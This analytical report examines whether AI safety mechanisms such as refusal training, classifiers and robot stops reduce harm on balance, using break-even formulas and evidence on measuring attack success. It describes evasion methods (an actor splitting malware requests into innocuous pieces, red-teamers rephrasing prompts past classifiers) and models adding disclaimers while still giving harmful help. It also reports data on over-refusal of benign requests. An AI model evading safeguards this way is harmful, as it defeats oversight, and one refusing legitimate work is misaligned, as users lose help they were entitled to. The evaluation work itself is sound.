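# Showing that an AI safety mechanism reduces harm on balance

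## What it means to verify that a safety mechanism reduces harm

A safety mechanism is anything that developers or operators add to an AI system to prevent harm. Examples include training that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, software that screens a model's inputs and outputs, limits on who may use a model, and the emergency stop on a robot. These mechanisms also cause harm, mostly by acting against people who meant no harm. Verifying that a mechanism reduces harm on balance means showing that it prevents more harm than it causes in actual use. Failure-First, a small research project on the safety of robots and other AI systems, proposed calling this "net safety verification" in a draft memo of March 2026.

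Anthropic's assessments indicated that its model Claude Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find anywhere else. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it therefore launched the model with a classifier (a smaller AI system trained to recognise certain subject matter) that blocked almost all biology questions and diverted them to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and these diversions fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Patients who want help with a lab result should now mostly reach Fable 5, but toxicologists are still diverted to Opus 5 because the classifier continues to block toxicology, along with virology and molecular design.

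Anthropic argues that the toxicologist's loss is worth it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on judgement. The announcement gives a figure for diversions avoided, but none for attacks stopped, attacks missed, or the harm to toxicologists from the remaining diversions.

### Mechanisms and terms

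Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. Classifiers are separate from the model and monitor its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and says they can block legitimate requests. Access limits restrict who can use a model or some of its capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to vetted organisations, with verification programmes through which life scientists and security teams can apply to use its advanced capabilities. Emergency stops apply to machines that move, such as a robot that freezes when a person comes near or a car that brakes when its sensors detect a pedestrian. If the sensors mistake a shadow for a pedestrian, the driver behind may hit the car. In February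 2022, US regulators opened an investigation into such "phantom braking" in about 416,000 Teslas, and Failure-First treats it as the closest precedent for a robot that freezes at the wrong moment.

Four terms do most of the work in any argument about whether such things help.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts to obtain harmful behaviour that succeed, under a stated set of attacks, number of tries and rule for judging success. The same response can count as a success under one rule and a failure under another. In February 2025 the programmer Willison (2025) took the first test question from a public demonstration of a classifier and gave it to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The question asked what protective equipment to use with high-purity soman, which a chemist with a legitimate reason to handle soman could also have asked. R1's response contained the precautions,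 followed by a warning that soman is a nerve agent normally restricted to authorised laboratories. Under the labelling rules in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), a warning does not cancel help already given, so the attempt succeeded if the precautions count as harmful help. A more lenient judge could treat the warning as caution and score the attempt as a failure.

An *iatrogenic event* is a harmful event that the mechanism causes while working as designed, and that would not have happened without it. The term comes from medicine, where it refers to harm caused by treatment. Ivan Illich's *Limits to Medicine* (1976), as described in Failure-First's *Four-Level Iatrogenesis Model*, distinguishes clinical harm to patients from people's growing dependence on medicine and the loss of their own capacity to look after their health. Only the clinical sense applies here. Failure-First's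 *Iatrogenic Safety* gives the example of an antibiotic that kills its target but also breeds resistant strains, a harm that comes from how the drug works rather than from anyone's mistake. Similarly, if a classifier blocks a harmless question because its designers set the threshold low, and someone comes to harm through the block, that is an iatrogenic event. Harm from a filter that crashes because of a programming bug doesn't count, because the filter wasn't working as designed.

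A *deployment context* is a setting of use with its own users, language, task, share of attackers and consequences of error. In the memo, Failure-First notes that a robot's safety freeze may be acceptable in a quiet warehouse aisle but may kill someone on a fast road. The share of attackers also varies. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a test of how well models separate dangerous biology from other biology, and starts from the premise that the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate.

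The *comparator* is what the mechanism is compared with, and people often leave it unstated. Fable 5's launch classifier has at least three. Compared with no classifier, it presumably stopped some dangerous help and also turned away a great many students and doctors. Compared with a delayed release, which is the comparison Anthropic makes, biologists lost little, since they would not have had the model anyway. Compared with the retrained version of August, it looks clumsy, but that version did not exist at launch. All three comparisons are fair, and "reduces harm" means something different in each.

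### Four outcomes for a request

Every request is either an attempt at misuse or a legitimate use, and the mechanism either acts on it or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | Mechanism acts | Mechanism does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt at misuse** | Attack stopped | Attack missed |
| **Legitimate use** | Legitimate use harmed | Legitimate use served |

Developers who report only the top row can make almost any mechanism look good, since a model that refuses everything misses no attacks. Some real models do refuse too much. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) describes an experiment that cut layers out of small language models and retrained what remained. Before the cuts, a Qwen model (from the Chinese company Alibaba) refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones. After the cuts and one kind of retraining, which used no safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts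 and 6% of benign ones, so each version did better on one row of the table.

A single score such as Youden's J does not settle whether a mechanism reduces harm on balance. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 19 models on biology prompts matched in everything but target and risk class, calculates J as the share of dangerous prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. The two Qwen versions have similar scores, 0.46 and 0.44, but one refuses half of the harmless prompts, while the other answers half of the dangerous ones. J treats a percentage point of either error as equally bad, regardless of how many attackers there are or how much harm a successful attack does. It is still a better guide than refusal rate alone. On the paired biology tasks in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for legitimate research and from 1% to 62%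 for concealed threats. When simply asked to do the task, models refused the legitimate research more often than the concealed threats, so a high refusal rate there is not evidence of protection.

Sorting responses into the table takes care. The program that counted refusals in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* at first missed some from Meta's Llama-3.2, because it searched for straight apostrophes and that model uses typographic ones. Some answers fit neither column. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* has separate labels for output that degenerates into repetition and for uncertain cases, so its refusal and harmful-compliance rates need not add up to one. A diversion to Opus 5 is not a full refusal either, because the toxicologist still gets an answer, though a worse one.

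"Legitimate use harmed" is the least precise of the four labels. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research* is a first-hand account of AI safeguards getting in the way of designing a Lassa fever vaccine after the Nigerian government called for one. The harm could be as small as an extra afternoon of work or as large as a delay to a vaccine that worked, and nobody could tell which from a log of blocked requests.

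The table also treats each request separately, while serious misuse tends to involve a series of requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted, describes an Iranian actor building surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less well when the actor split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces across sessions. Measured request by request, Claude did well on the openly malicious requests, but the actor still got the malware.

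### Claims that fall short of a net reduction

People defending a safety mechanism often establish something true and useful that is weaker than the claim that it reduces harm on balance.

Showing that a safety mechanism works as specified does not show that it reduces harm. Two of the biological cases in Anthropic's report concern researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to design venom peptides and re-engineer toxins. The biology classifier let most of this through. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these were novel compounds that could become medicines or poisons. The company does not assert that the researchers meant harm. In the table, their requests count as legitimate uses served if they wanted painkillers, but as attacks missed if the programme behind them wanted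 incapacitating agents. The classifier met its specification in either case. A mechanism can also work as specified while hindering legitimate work, as when Fable 5 diverts a toxicologist.

A drop in attack success on a test is better evidence, because it at least concerns the right kind of harm, but it leaves out the effect on benign tasks. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) studied defences for AI agents and found that every defence tested on the AgentHarm benchmark also substantially increased refusals of benign tasks across the underlying models. Much of the fall in performance on those tasks seems to have come from refusals rather than failed attempts. The study uses a combined score, the harmonic mean of the benign score and one minus the harm score, which is high only when an agent does the harmless tasks and avoids the harmful ones. That is a sensible way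 to rank defences on a benchmark. But the formula alone determines how much lost help a gain in safety can offset, and it doesn't account for how much a lost task or a completed crime would harm people outside the test.

The claim that a mechanism reduces harm on balance compares the system with the mechanism to the same system with the comparator in its place. This is separate from the claim that the whole system is safe, since a safe system can contain a mechanism that adds nothing or does more harm than good, and a dangerous system can contain one that helps a lot. Developers rarely rely on one mechanism. For known chemical and biological weapons, a risk report from Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid response and protection of the model's weights. The absence of a disaster doesn't show which of these, if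 any, prevented one. A mechanism's effect also depends on the rest of the system. In another of the Anthropic cases, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt avian influenza to mammals. Classifiers on stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical. Had those two unguarded models been strong, the same classifiers would have achieved much less.

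### The memo behind the name

Failure-First's draft memo LR-48, dated 22 March 2026, is mostly about product liability for injuries caused by safety features, but its last pages describe three services the project could sell. One is "net safety verification", which would give the customer an empirical demonstration that a mechanism produces "a net reduction in harm across the full range of deployment contexts". The analysis would compare the attack success rate without the mechanism to the rate of iatrogenic events (harms caused by the mechanism itself) with it. In its advice to manufacturers, Failure-First also asks for the severity of iatrogenic events in representative contexts, because a rate alone counts minor and fatal injuries equally.

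The memo is more valuable for the question it raises than as an authority. It is not peer-reviewed, it warns that a solicitor should check it before anyone acts on it, and it ends with an advertisement for the project's services. Failure-First admits in a companion report on a "Hippocratic Principle" for AI safety that all its data come from one research group and need independent replication. That report also gives the size of one key sample as 58 in one place and 173 in another. The line "No agent was instructed to investigate iatrogenesis" in Failure-First's *Safety Interventions as Attack Surfaces* suggests, but does not establish, that AI agents wrote some of the project's reports. The project has also sketched a "therapeutic index" in which a value below 1.0 means net harm, but it calls its estimates illustrative.

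As a proposal, the comparison has problems that better data would not fix. "Across the full range of deployment contexts" could mean that harm falls in total, or that it falls in every context. A mechanism that helps millions of English speakers and hurts a smaller group of Japanese speakers passes on the first reading but fails on the second. The companion report from Failure-First takes the stricter view that a mechanism should reduce harm in every context tested, or its makers should exclude the contexts where it does not.

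The project's memo also counts some missed attacks as harm caused by safety mechanisms. In the project's tests of models that control robots, half of the responses paired a safety disclaimer with the harmful action, and the memo includes these in its count. But by the project's own account, an untrained model would have complied too, so the harmful action would have happened without the mechanism. The disclaimer adds iatrogenic harm only if someone trusts it and stops checking for harm.

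The largest gap is the lack of an attack success rate measured with the safety mechanism switched on. Suppose that 40% of attacks on a robot succeed without its safety filter, and that the filter causes a harmful freeze in one of every thousand tasks. These figures don't show that the filter reduces harm on balance, however large the difference between them, because neither would change if the filter stopped no attacks. Attack success without the filter measures how much harm there was to prevent. To learn how much the filter prevented, a tester has to run the attacks again with it switched on.

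## Net harm as a quantity

The Failure-First memo describes the two rates it would compare as the "denominator and numerator" of a risk-utility analysis, but neither their ratio nor their difference is meaningful. The comparison lacks the attack success rate with the mechanism on and the rate of harmful events in legitimate use with it off. The second rate is needed because some harmful events in legitimate use would happen even without the mechanism.

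The rate of false refusals without any defence can be large. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran 100 benign prompts through several defences and counted every unanswered prompt as a false refusal. The rate was 26% with a guard model and 8% with no defence, so the guard added 18 points. A prompt that primes the model to refuse blocks nothing itself, but false refusals rose to 39% with it because the model turned down requests it would otherwise have answered. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, the false refusal rate with the same priming prompt was 86%, which includes any prompts the model would have refused without the priming.

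Testers can also credit a guardrail with stopping attacks that the model would have refused anyway. If a model alone would refuse 90 of 100 attacks and a guardrail in front of it blocks 95, the guardrail prevented at most 10 successful attacks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what share of the refusals credited to a guardrail is due to the guardrail itself, and notes that correcting this error lowers published safety numbers.

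A tester who has all four rates still cannot subtract one pair from the other, because attack success is a share of attacks, while harmful events are a share of legitimate uses, which usually far outnumber attacks. The harm per event also varies. A successful attack might help someone poison a water supply or might only produce an offensive poem, and a false refusal might lead to a death or waste ten seconds of a user's time.

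### Net benefit per request

A short calculation puts the rates on one scale. Let π, the attack share, be the fraction of requests that are attempts at misuse. A fraction s₀ of these attempts succeed without the mechanism, and a fraction s₁ succeed with it. Some successes add no harm, because the attacker would have found the same help in a library or from another model. So let u be the share of successes that cause harm that would not otherwise have happened, and let A be the harm in each such case. Among legitimate requests, a fraction i₀ end in a harmful event without the mechanism and a fraction i₁ with it, and each of these events does harm B.

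The expected harm per request is then:

Without the mechanism: πs₀uA + (1 − π)i₀B

With the mechanism: πs₁uA + (1 − π)i₁B

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives the net benefit:

Net benefit per request = π(s₀ − s₁)uA − (1 − π)(i₁ − i₀)B

The mechanism reduces harm on balance when this is positive. If it lowers attack success and raises the rate of harmful events, that happens when:

uA/B > [(1 − π)/π] × [(i₁ − i₀)/(s₀ − s₁)]

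The left side is the severity ratio, the expected harm of one successful attack divided by the harm of one iatrogenic event. The right side is the break-even severity ratio. It contains only frequencies, which testers can at least try to count. The severity ratio also depends on how one values A and B, which law and medicine approach differently. Two people who disagree about how bad a blocked question is can still agree on the break-even ratio, and then argue about whether the true ratio is above or below it.

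The formula uses averages. It assumes that all the rates describe the same population of requests, and that the attack share stays the same after the mechanism is introduced, though attackers may well give up or try harder. If the mechanism stops clumsy attacks but misses skilled ones that do more damage, each kind of attack needs its own term in the sum instead of a single A.

### A worked example

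A hypothetical health chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse. Adding a filter reduces the share of these attempts that succeed from 80% to 5%. It also raises the share of legitimate requests that end badly for the person, perhaps because they give up on a question about a drug interaction, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

| | Requests | Harmful outcomes without filter | Harmful outcomes with filter | Change |
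|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 80 | 5 | −75 |
| Legitimate use | 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about +5,000 |

The filter averts 75 successful attacks and causes about 5,000 harmful events, so it reduces harm only if a successful attack is, on average, more than about 67 times as harmful as an event the filter causes. Comparing 80% with 0.6%, as the memo proposes, would make the filter look clearly beneficial. Comparing the correct differences, 75 percentage points and half a point, would have the same effect if the comparison ignored how rare attacks are.

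The threshold of 67 is easier to meet for some attacks than for others. Help with a nerve agent is surely more than 67 times as bad as a wasted afternoon, but an offensive joke is not 67 times as bad as a missed drug interaction. The threshold rises if attackers have alternatives. If three-quarters of successful attackers would have found equivalent help elsewhere, u is 0.25, and A has to be about 267 times B.

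Designers would improve this filter more by reducing the extra harmful events than by stopping more attacks. Halving the extra harmful events would lower the break-even ratio from 67 to 33, whereas stopping every attack instead of 95% of them would lower it only to 62. The attack share affects the ratio more than either change, since the ratio is 6.7 if 1 in 1,000 requests is an attack and 667 if 1 in 100,000 is. If the attack share is known only to within a factor of ten, so is the break-even ratio, however carefully the filter was tested.

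The half-point rise in harmful events is also hard to measure. In a test with 100 legitimate requests, the most likely number of harmful events with this filter is zero, so the tester might conclude that the filter did no harm. A sample of that size can detect large effects. For the 39% false refusals under the priming prompt, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives a 95% interval of 30% to 49%, which is wide but clearly above the 8% baseline. A sample that small could not reliably detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, but at a low attack share that rise can still determine whether the filter reduces harm.

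### The base-rate problem

This arithmetic is a known problem in detecting break-ins on computer networks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake greatly outnumber the sick. Most people guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is (its base rate).

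Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 show signs of intrusion. If a detector flags all of these records and only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, that figure drops only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

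Axelsson assumed these numbers for the sake of argument. He worried that the person responding to the alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. The same concern applies to AI systems wherever people review what a classifier flags. It doesn't apply to an automatic filter, which works the same way however many of its earlier blocks were wrong. A low share of correct blocks can then be acceptable if the attacks are bad enough. The filter on the health chatbot averts one attack for every 67 harmful events it causes, so it reduces harm on balance if an attack is more than 67 times as bad as one of those events.

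Axelsson also calculated that one can learn very little from the absence of an alarm. When intrusions are this rare, nearly every record that raises no alarm is harmless, whatever the detector's quality. Similarly, if 1 in 10,000 requests to an AI system were an attack, a developer could truthfully report that 99.99% of the requests its filter let through were legitimate, even if the filter stopped nothing.

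### Decision curve analysis

Base rates show how many interventions are mistaken, but not how many mistakes are worth accepting. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method for working this out in medical statistics, where it was used to judge models that predict disease. Researchers had mostly judged such models by their accuracy, which isn't enough to determine whether doctors should use them.

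The method starts from the *threshold probability*, the risk of disease at which a patient would just opt for treatment. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. Out of five men at exactly 20% risk, one has cancer and four do not. If a biopsy is only just worthwhile at that risk, finding the one cancer must balance four unnecessary biopsies, so the man regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general the weight on a false positive is the odds at the threshold:

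Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the threshold probability.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, apply this to 100 men with raised levels of a protein that can indicate prostate cancer, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. Doctors could biopsy all of them, or only the 72 who test positive on a new blood marker, of whom 22 have high-grade cancer. Suppose a urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer. This implies that finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone then has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9, or 16.7 per hundred men, while using the marker gives 22 − 50/9, or 16.4. The marker's net benefit is slightly lower because it misses three cancers, even though it spares 25 men without high-grade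 cancer a painful and somewhat risky procedure. A urologist who would do at most five biopsies per cancer should use the marker, which would then have a net benefit of 9.5, against 6.25 for biopsying everyone.

The crossing point comes from the same division as in the filter example. The marker spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy and misses 3 cancers, so it is the better choice only if a missed cancer is less than about 8.3 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Calculating that threshold from the marker's sensitivity of 88% (the share of cancers it catches) and specificity of 33% (the share of healthy men it clears) also requires knowing how common the cancer was.

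Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, write the formula in terms of those rates:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold. Dividing the net benefit per request by uA gives an expression of the same form, in which the attack share is the prevalence, s₀ − s₁ replaces sensitivity, i₁ − i₀ replaces the false positive rate, and w is B/uA. The result is measured in successful attacks averted. If a successful attack is 100 times as bad as a harmful refusal, the health chatbot's filter has a net benefit of 75 − 50, or 25 per million requests, the same as a filter that averted 25 successful attacks and never harmed a legitimate user. If an attack is only 50 times as bad, the net benefit is −25.

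The threshold also shows what severity ratio a classifier's cut-off implies. If a classifier estimates the probability that a request is an attack that would succeed, and blocks anything above 50%, its designers are treating a successful attack as no worse than turning away a legitimate user. That is hard to defend for biological weapons. A severity ratio of 67 would justify blocking at a probability of about 1.5%. This reasoning holds only if the classifier's scores are true probabilities, and they often are not. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts may give a score of 0.5 to a request that is very unlikely to be an attack.

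Vickers and colleagues calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds and plot the result as a *decision curve*, so doctors don't have to agree on one threshold. In their example, a urologist puts his own threshold at about 10%, can imagine colleagues doing biopsies at 6% or 7%, and would rule out thresholds below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies lead to infection. He also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%. The limits of 5% and 20% correspond to severity ratios of 19 and 4. Across that whole range, a statistical model has a higher net benefit than either the marker or biopsying everyone, so doctors can adopt it even if their thresholds differ.

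The equivalent range for AI would probably be much wider. Urologists have seen both missed cancers and infected biopsies, but nobody has seen enough AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons to judge what the ratio should be. A decision curve over a wide range can still help. If a filter has a positive net benefit at every ratio from 10 to 10,000, the disagreement doesn't matter. If it breaks even at 500, the disagreement narrows to whether the ratio is above or below 500.

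The net benefit calculation needs a further term when a mechanism burdens everyone. For models that require an unpleasant or costly procedure, Vickers and colleagues describe a "test harm" that investigators subtract from the net benefit. If doctors would do at most 30 scans to find one cancer with a perfect test, the test harm is 1/30 per patient. A filter that delays every reply, or asks every user for identification, imposes a similar burden. At a severity ratio of 100, the health chatbot's filter had a net benefit equivalent to preventing 25 successful attacks per million requests, so a burden on each request equal to 1/40,000 of the harm from a successful attack would cancel that benefit.

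The medical method relies on knowledge that AI developers usually lack. Every man in the data that Vickers, Cronin and colleagues used had a biopsy, so the researchers could count true and false positives. But after a classifier blocks a request, nobody normally finds out what the person wanted it for.

### Break-even ratios from published tests

A few studies of AI refusals report enough numbers to apply the break-even formula. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that models which accept images refuse more often when a user attaches an image to a question, even an irrelevant one. This effect is unintended, but it acts like a safety mechanism. On borderline prompts from three models, attaching an image raised refusals of benign questions by 51, 34 and 23 percentage points and reduced harm on harmful questions by 18, 5 and 6 points. If 10% of requests are attacks, the formula gives severity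 ratios of about 26, 61 and 35. At 1% the ratios are about 281, 673 and 380, and at 0.1% they range from roughly 2,800 to 6,800.

These figures make the image effect look a little worse than it is. The paper measured refusals on borderline questions, such as benign questions about self-harm or illegal activity, but most questions people ask a chatbot are not borderline. The attack share in the formula must therefore be the share of attacks among borderline requests, which is presumably higher than the share in all traffic. Combining a refusal rate from borderline prompts with an attack share from ordinary traffic makes almost any mechanism look terrible. The paper reports benefit and harm separately, "never as a ratio", because the unmeasured attack share matters far more than the differences between models. This is reasonable, but readers who have to make a decision will need to combine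 the two, and a table covering several attack shares is a fair way to do it.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three ready-made filters on medical queries. Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful queries, but Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of benign clinical queries, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of harmful queries and almost no benign ones. The calculation below assumes that 1 in 10,000 queries is harmful, that OpenAI's service blocks no benign queries, and that the model would have answered every query if there were no filter.

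| Filter | Harmful queries blocked per million requests | Benign queries blocked per million requests | Break-even ratio against no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 98 | about 64,000 | about 650 |
| ShieldGemma | 98 | about 13,000 | about 130 |
| OpenAI moderation | 46 | about 0 | about 0 |

ShieldGemma is a better choice than Llama-Guard at any attack share and any severity ratio, because it blocks about as many harmful queries and fewer benign ones. Compared with OpenAI's service, ShieldGemma blocks 52 more harmful queries per million but also about 13,000 more benign ones, so it is the better choice only if the severity ratio exceeds 250. At a ratio of 200, ShieldGemma is better than no filter but worse than OpenAI's service. A company that compared it only with no filter would correctly report a net reduction in harm, but would miss that OpenAI's service reduces harm more.

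The calculation overstates the benefit of all three filters, because the models behind them had safety training and would have refused some harmful queries without a filter. Treating OpenAI's false positive rate as zero is also risky. The 64 benign queries that Llama-Guard blocked imply that the test included about 1,000 benign queries, too few to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 1 in 1,000. At the higher rate, OpenAI's filter would block about 1,000 benign questions in a million requests, and its break-even ratio would rise from 0 to about 22.

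### The therapeutic index

Failure-First has sketched a therapeutic index that divides the benefit of a safety intervention by the harm it causes, so a value below 1 means net harm. It measures both at what the project calls the harm layer, where the damage occurs. For a robot, that layer is its movements, regardless of the text it produces.

The cost is a sum of five terms:

- direct harm, where the intervention makes behaviour worse
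- false confidence, where a safety certificate discourages further protection
- attention displacement, where a long context dilutes the safety instructions
- disclosure, where published test methods help attackers
- hedging, where a model adds a disclaimer and the robot performs the harmful action anyway

The name comes from pharmacology, where the therapeutic index is the ratio of the dose that harms half of patients (or kills half of the animals in a test) to the dose that works for half. It shows how much room a doctor has for error. The index for AI compares benefits with costs rather than two doses, so it has little in common with the original beyond the name.

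Failure-First gives illustrative values for several interventions. Safety training for a text-only chatbot and physical limits on a robot's force and speed both have values far above 1. The value of safety training for a robot ranges from 0.3 to 1.5. Adversarial testing followed by certification has a value of 0.2 to 0.8 for robots, largely on the assumption that a certificate would discourage companies from adding physical protection. For groups of AI agents that work in Japanese, the value is below zero. Failure-First also suggests allowing deployment "without special monitoring" when the value is 5 or more, and not approving robots when it is below 1.

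No one measured any of these values, as the report acknowledges. It adds that nobody can compute the index rigorously until there are standard ways to measure harm from a robot's actions. Even if the range for safety-trained robots were sound, it would not settle the question, because it includes values above and below 1.

The accounting would also have to be fixed before better data could help. The five costs are in different units, so they can't be added together. Attention displacement is a rise in attack success, hedging is a fraction of responses, and the figure for direct harm is a standardised effect size from a simulation study. Hedging also seems to be counted twice in the robot estimate. Failure-First uses the robot responses that paired a disclaimer with the harmful action to argue both that the benefit of safety training is low and that its cost is high. In the net benefit formula,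 these cases are attacks that succeeded despite the mechanism, so they already reduce the gap between s₀ and s₁.

The negative value for Japanese points to a deeper problem with using a ratio, which is that the definition doesn't specify whether a given harm should be added to the denominator or subtracted from the numerator. The index can fall below zero only if some harm is subtracted from the numerator. Suppose an intervention prevents 100 units of harm and causes 30, of which 20 come from one side effect. Putting all 30 in the denominator gives 100/30, or 3.3. Subtracting the side effect from the numerator instead gives 80/10, or 8. The net reduction is 70 units either way, but under the proposed cut-offs the intervention needs mandatory monitoring at 3.3 and no special monitoring at 8.

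A ratio also doesn't show scale. Suppose that a successful attack on the health chatbot is 200 times as bad as a harmful refusal. Measured in harmful refusals, the chatbot's filter prevents 15,000 units of harm per million requests and causes 5,000, for a ratio of 3 and a net reduction of 10,000. A filter that blocks fewer requests, averting 20 attacks and causing 200 harmful refusals, prevents 4,000 units and causes 200. Its ratio is 20, but its net reduction is only 3,800. A filter that blocked one obvious attack and nothing else would have an infinite ratio, so ranking mechanisms by ratio would favour those that rarely act.

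Ratios are useful for showing how wrong the inputs can be before the conclusion changes. At a ratio of 3, the filter would still reduce harm on balance if a false refusal did nearly three times the estimated harm. At a ratio of 20, a false refusal could do nearly 20 times the estimated harm. The difference of 10,000 units doesn't show this by itself, so it makes sense to report both, but to choose between mechanisms by the difference.

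Measuring the index for a safety-trained robot would take the same kind of data as the net benefit formula. A later Failure-First report describes the required experiment, which would compare the physical outcomes of robots with and without the safety training, on real machines or in simulation.

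## Attack success rate as a measure of harm prevented

In the net benefit formula, the harm that a mechanism prevents is π(s₀ − s₁)uA. Developers often publish something close to s₀ − s₁, the fall in attack success, and it is tempting to read that as the harm prevented. The reading is correct only if all of the following hold:

- The attacks in the test resemble the ones that real attackers make.
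- The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, decides correctly.
- The rate counts attackers rather than tries.
- A successful attack would have led to harm.
- The attacker could not have got the same help elsewhere.

Each of these fails to some degree in practice. Some failures make a mechanism look better than it is, and others make it look worse.

### Test attacks and real attacks

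An attack success rate is an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that a test of attacks matters for what it implies about other attacks, just as a drug trial matters for what it implies about other patients. They ask testers to state a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which goals attackers have, how common each goal is, and what resources attackers can use. Studies often skip this step, choosing prompts based on a vague idea of safety and then reporting a percentage.

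The choice of attacks can greatly change the measured success rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a Claude model with ordinary safety training but without the classifiers that the paper tests. The model gave harmful answers to about 14% of a sample of prompts from human red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) and to 86% of the attacks that the researchers generated with a program.

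Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers and red-teamers produced the two sets. The red-teamers often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, so even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of their prompts. For the generated set, the researchers discarded any prompt that didn't get a harmful answer from such a model. Either figure could serve as "attack success without classifiers", but a classifier could lower it by at most 14 points on the red-teamers' set and 86 on the generated set.

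Some test prompts aren't attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier comparison of attack methods and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. A filter that blocks the dating question lowers the measured attack success rate, even though it has turned away a legitimate user. The mislabeled prompt therefore adds a false gain to one row of the table of outcomes and leaves a loss out of the other.

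Real misuse can also look quite unlike a list of single prompts. The Iranian actor, for example, split the work of building malware into innocent-looking pieces. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that attackers develop new methods against defences that used to work. A success rate measured with older attacks will therefore tend to be too low.

### Errors in judging success

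A language model usually does the judging, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and mistakes a share f of the failures for successes, the measured rate will on average be:

Measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. But the judge leans towards calling one system's answers harmful and the other's harmless, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Something similar has happened in practice with Claude 2.1, which had a way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for harmful. They rarely made this mistake with other models.

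If t and f stay the same when the mechanism is switched on, the measured fall in attack success is the true fall multiplied by t − f. For example, the filter on the hypothetical health chatbot lowers attack success from 80% to 5%. A judge with t at 90% and f at 10% would measure a fall from 74% to 14%, which is 60 percentage points instead of 75, so the error at least understates the benefit.

A mechanism that changes how harmful answers look is more worrying. Suppose safety training teaches a model to put a warning before its harmful answers without removing any of the help, and the judge now recognises only half of the successful attacks. True attack success stays at 80%, but the measured rate falls from 74% to 42%. The developer would report a 32-point improvement even though the training prevented no harm. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately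 for each system and attack method. For the same reason, it should be checked separately with the mechanism on and off.

People can also exploit the way answers are graded. In the Anthropic study, graders awarded points for each expected piece of technical content in an answer. The most successful red-teamers mostly took advantage of this, for instance by getting very long answers that were likely to include more of the expected content. The researchers believe that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of an unguarded model. The inflated scores make the classifiers look less effective than they were.

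### Tries and attackers

A person who wants something from a chatbot can ask again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

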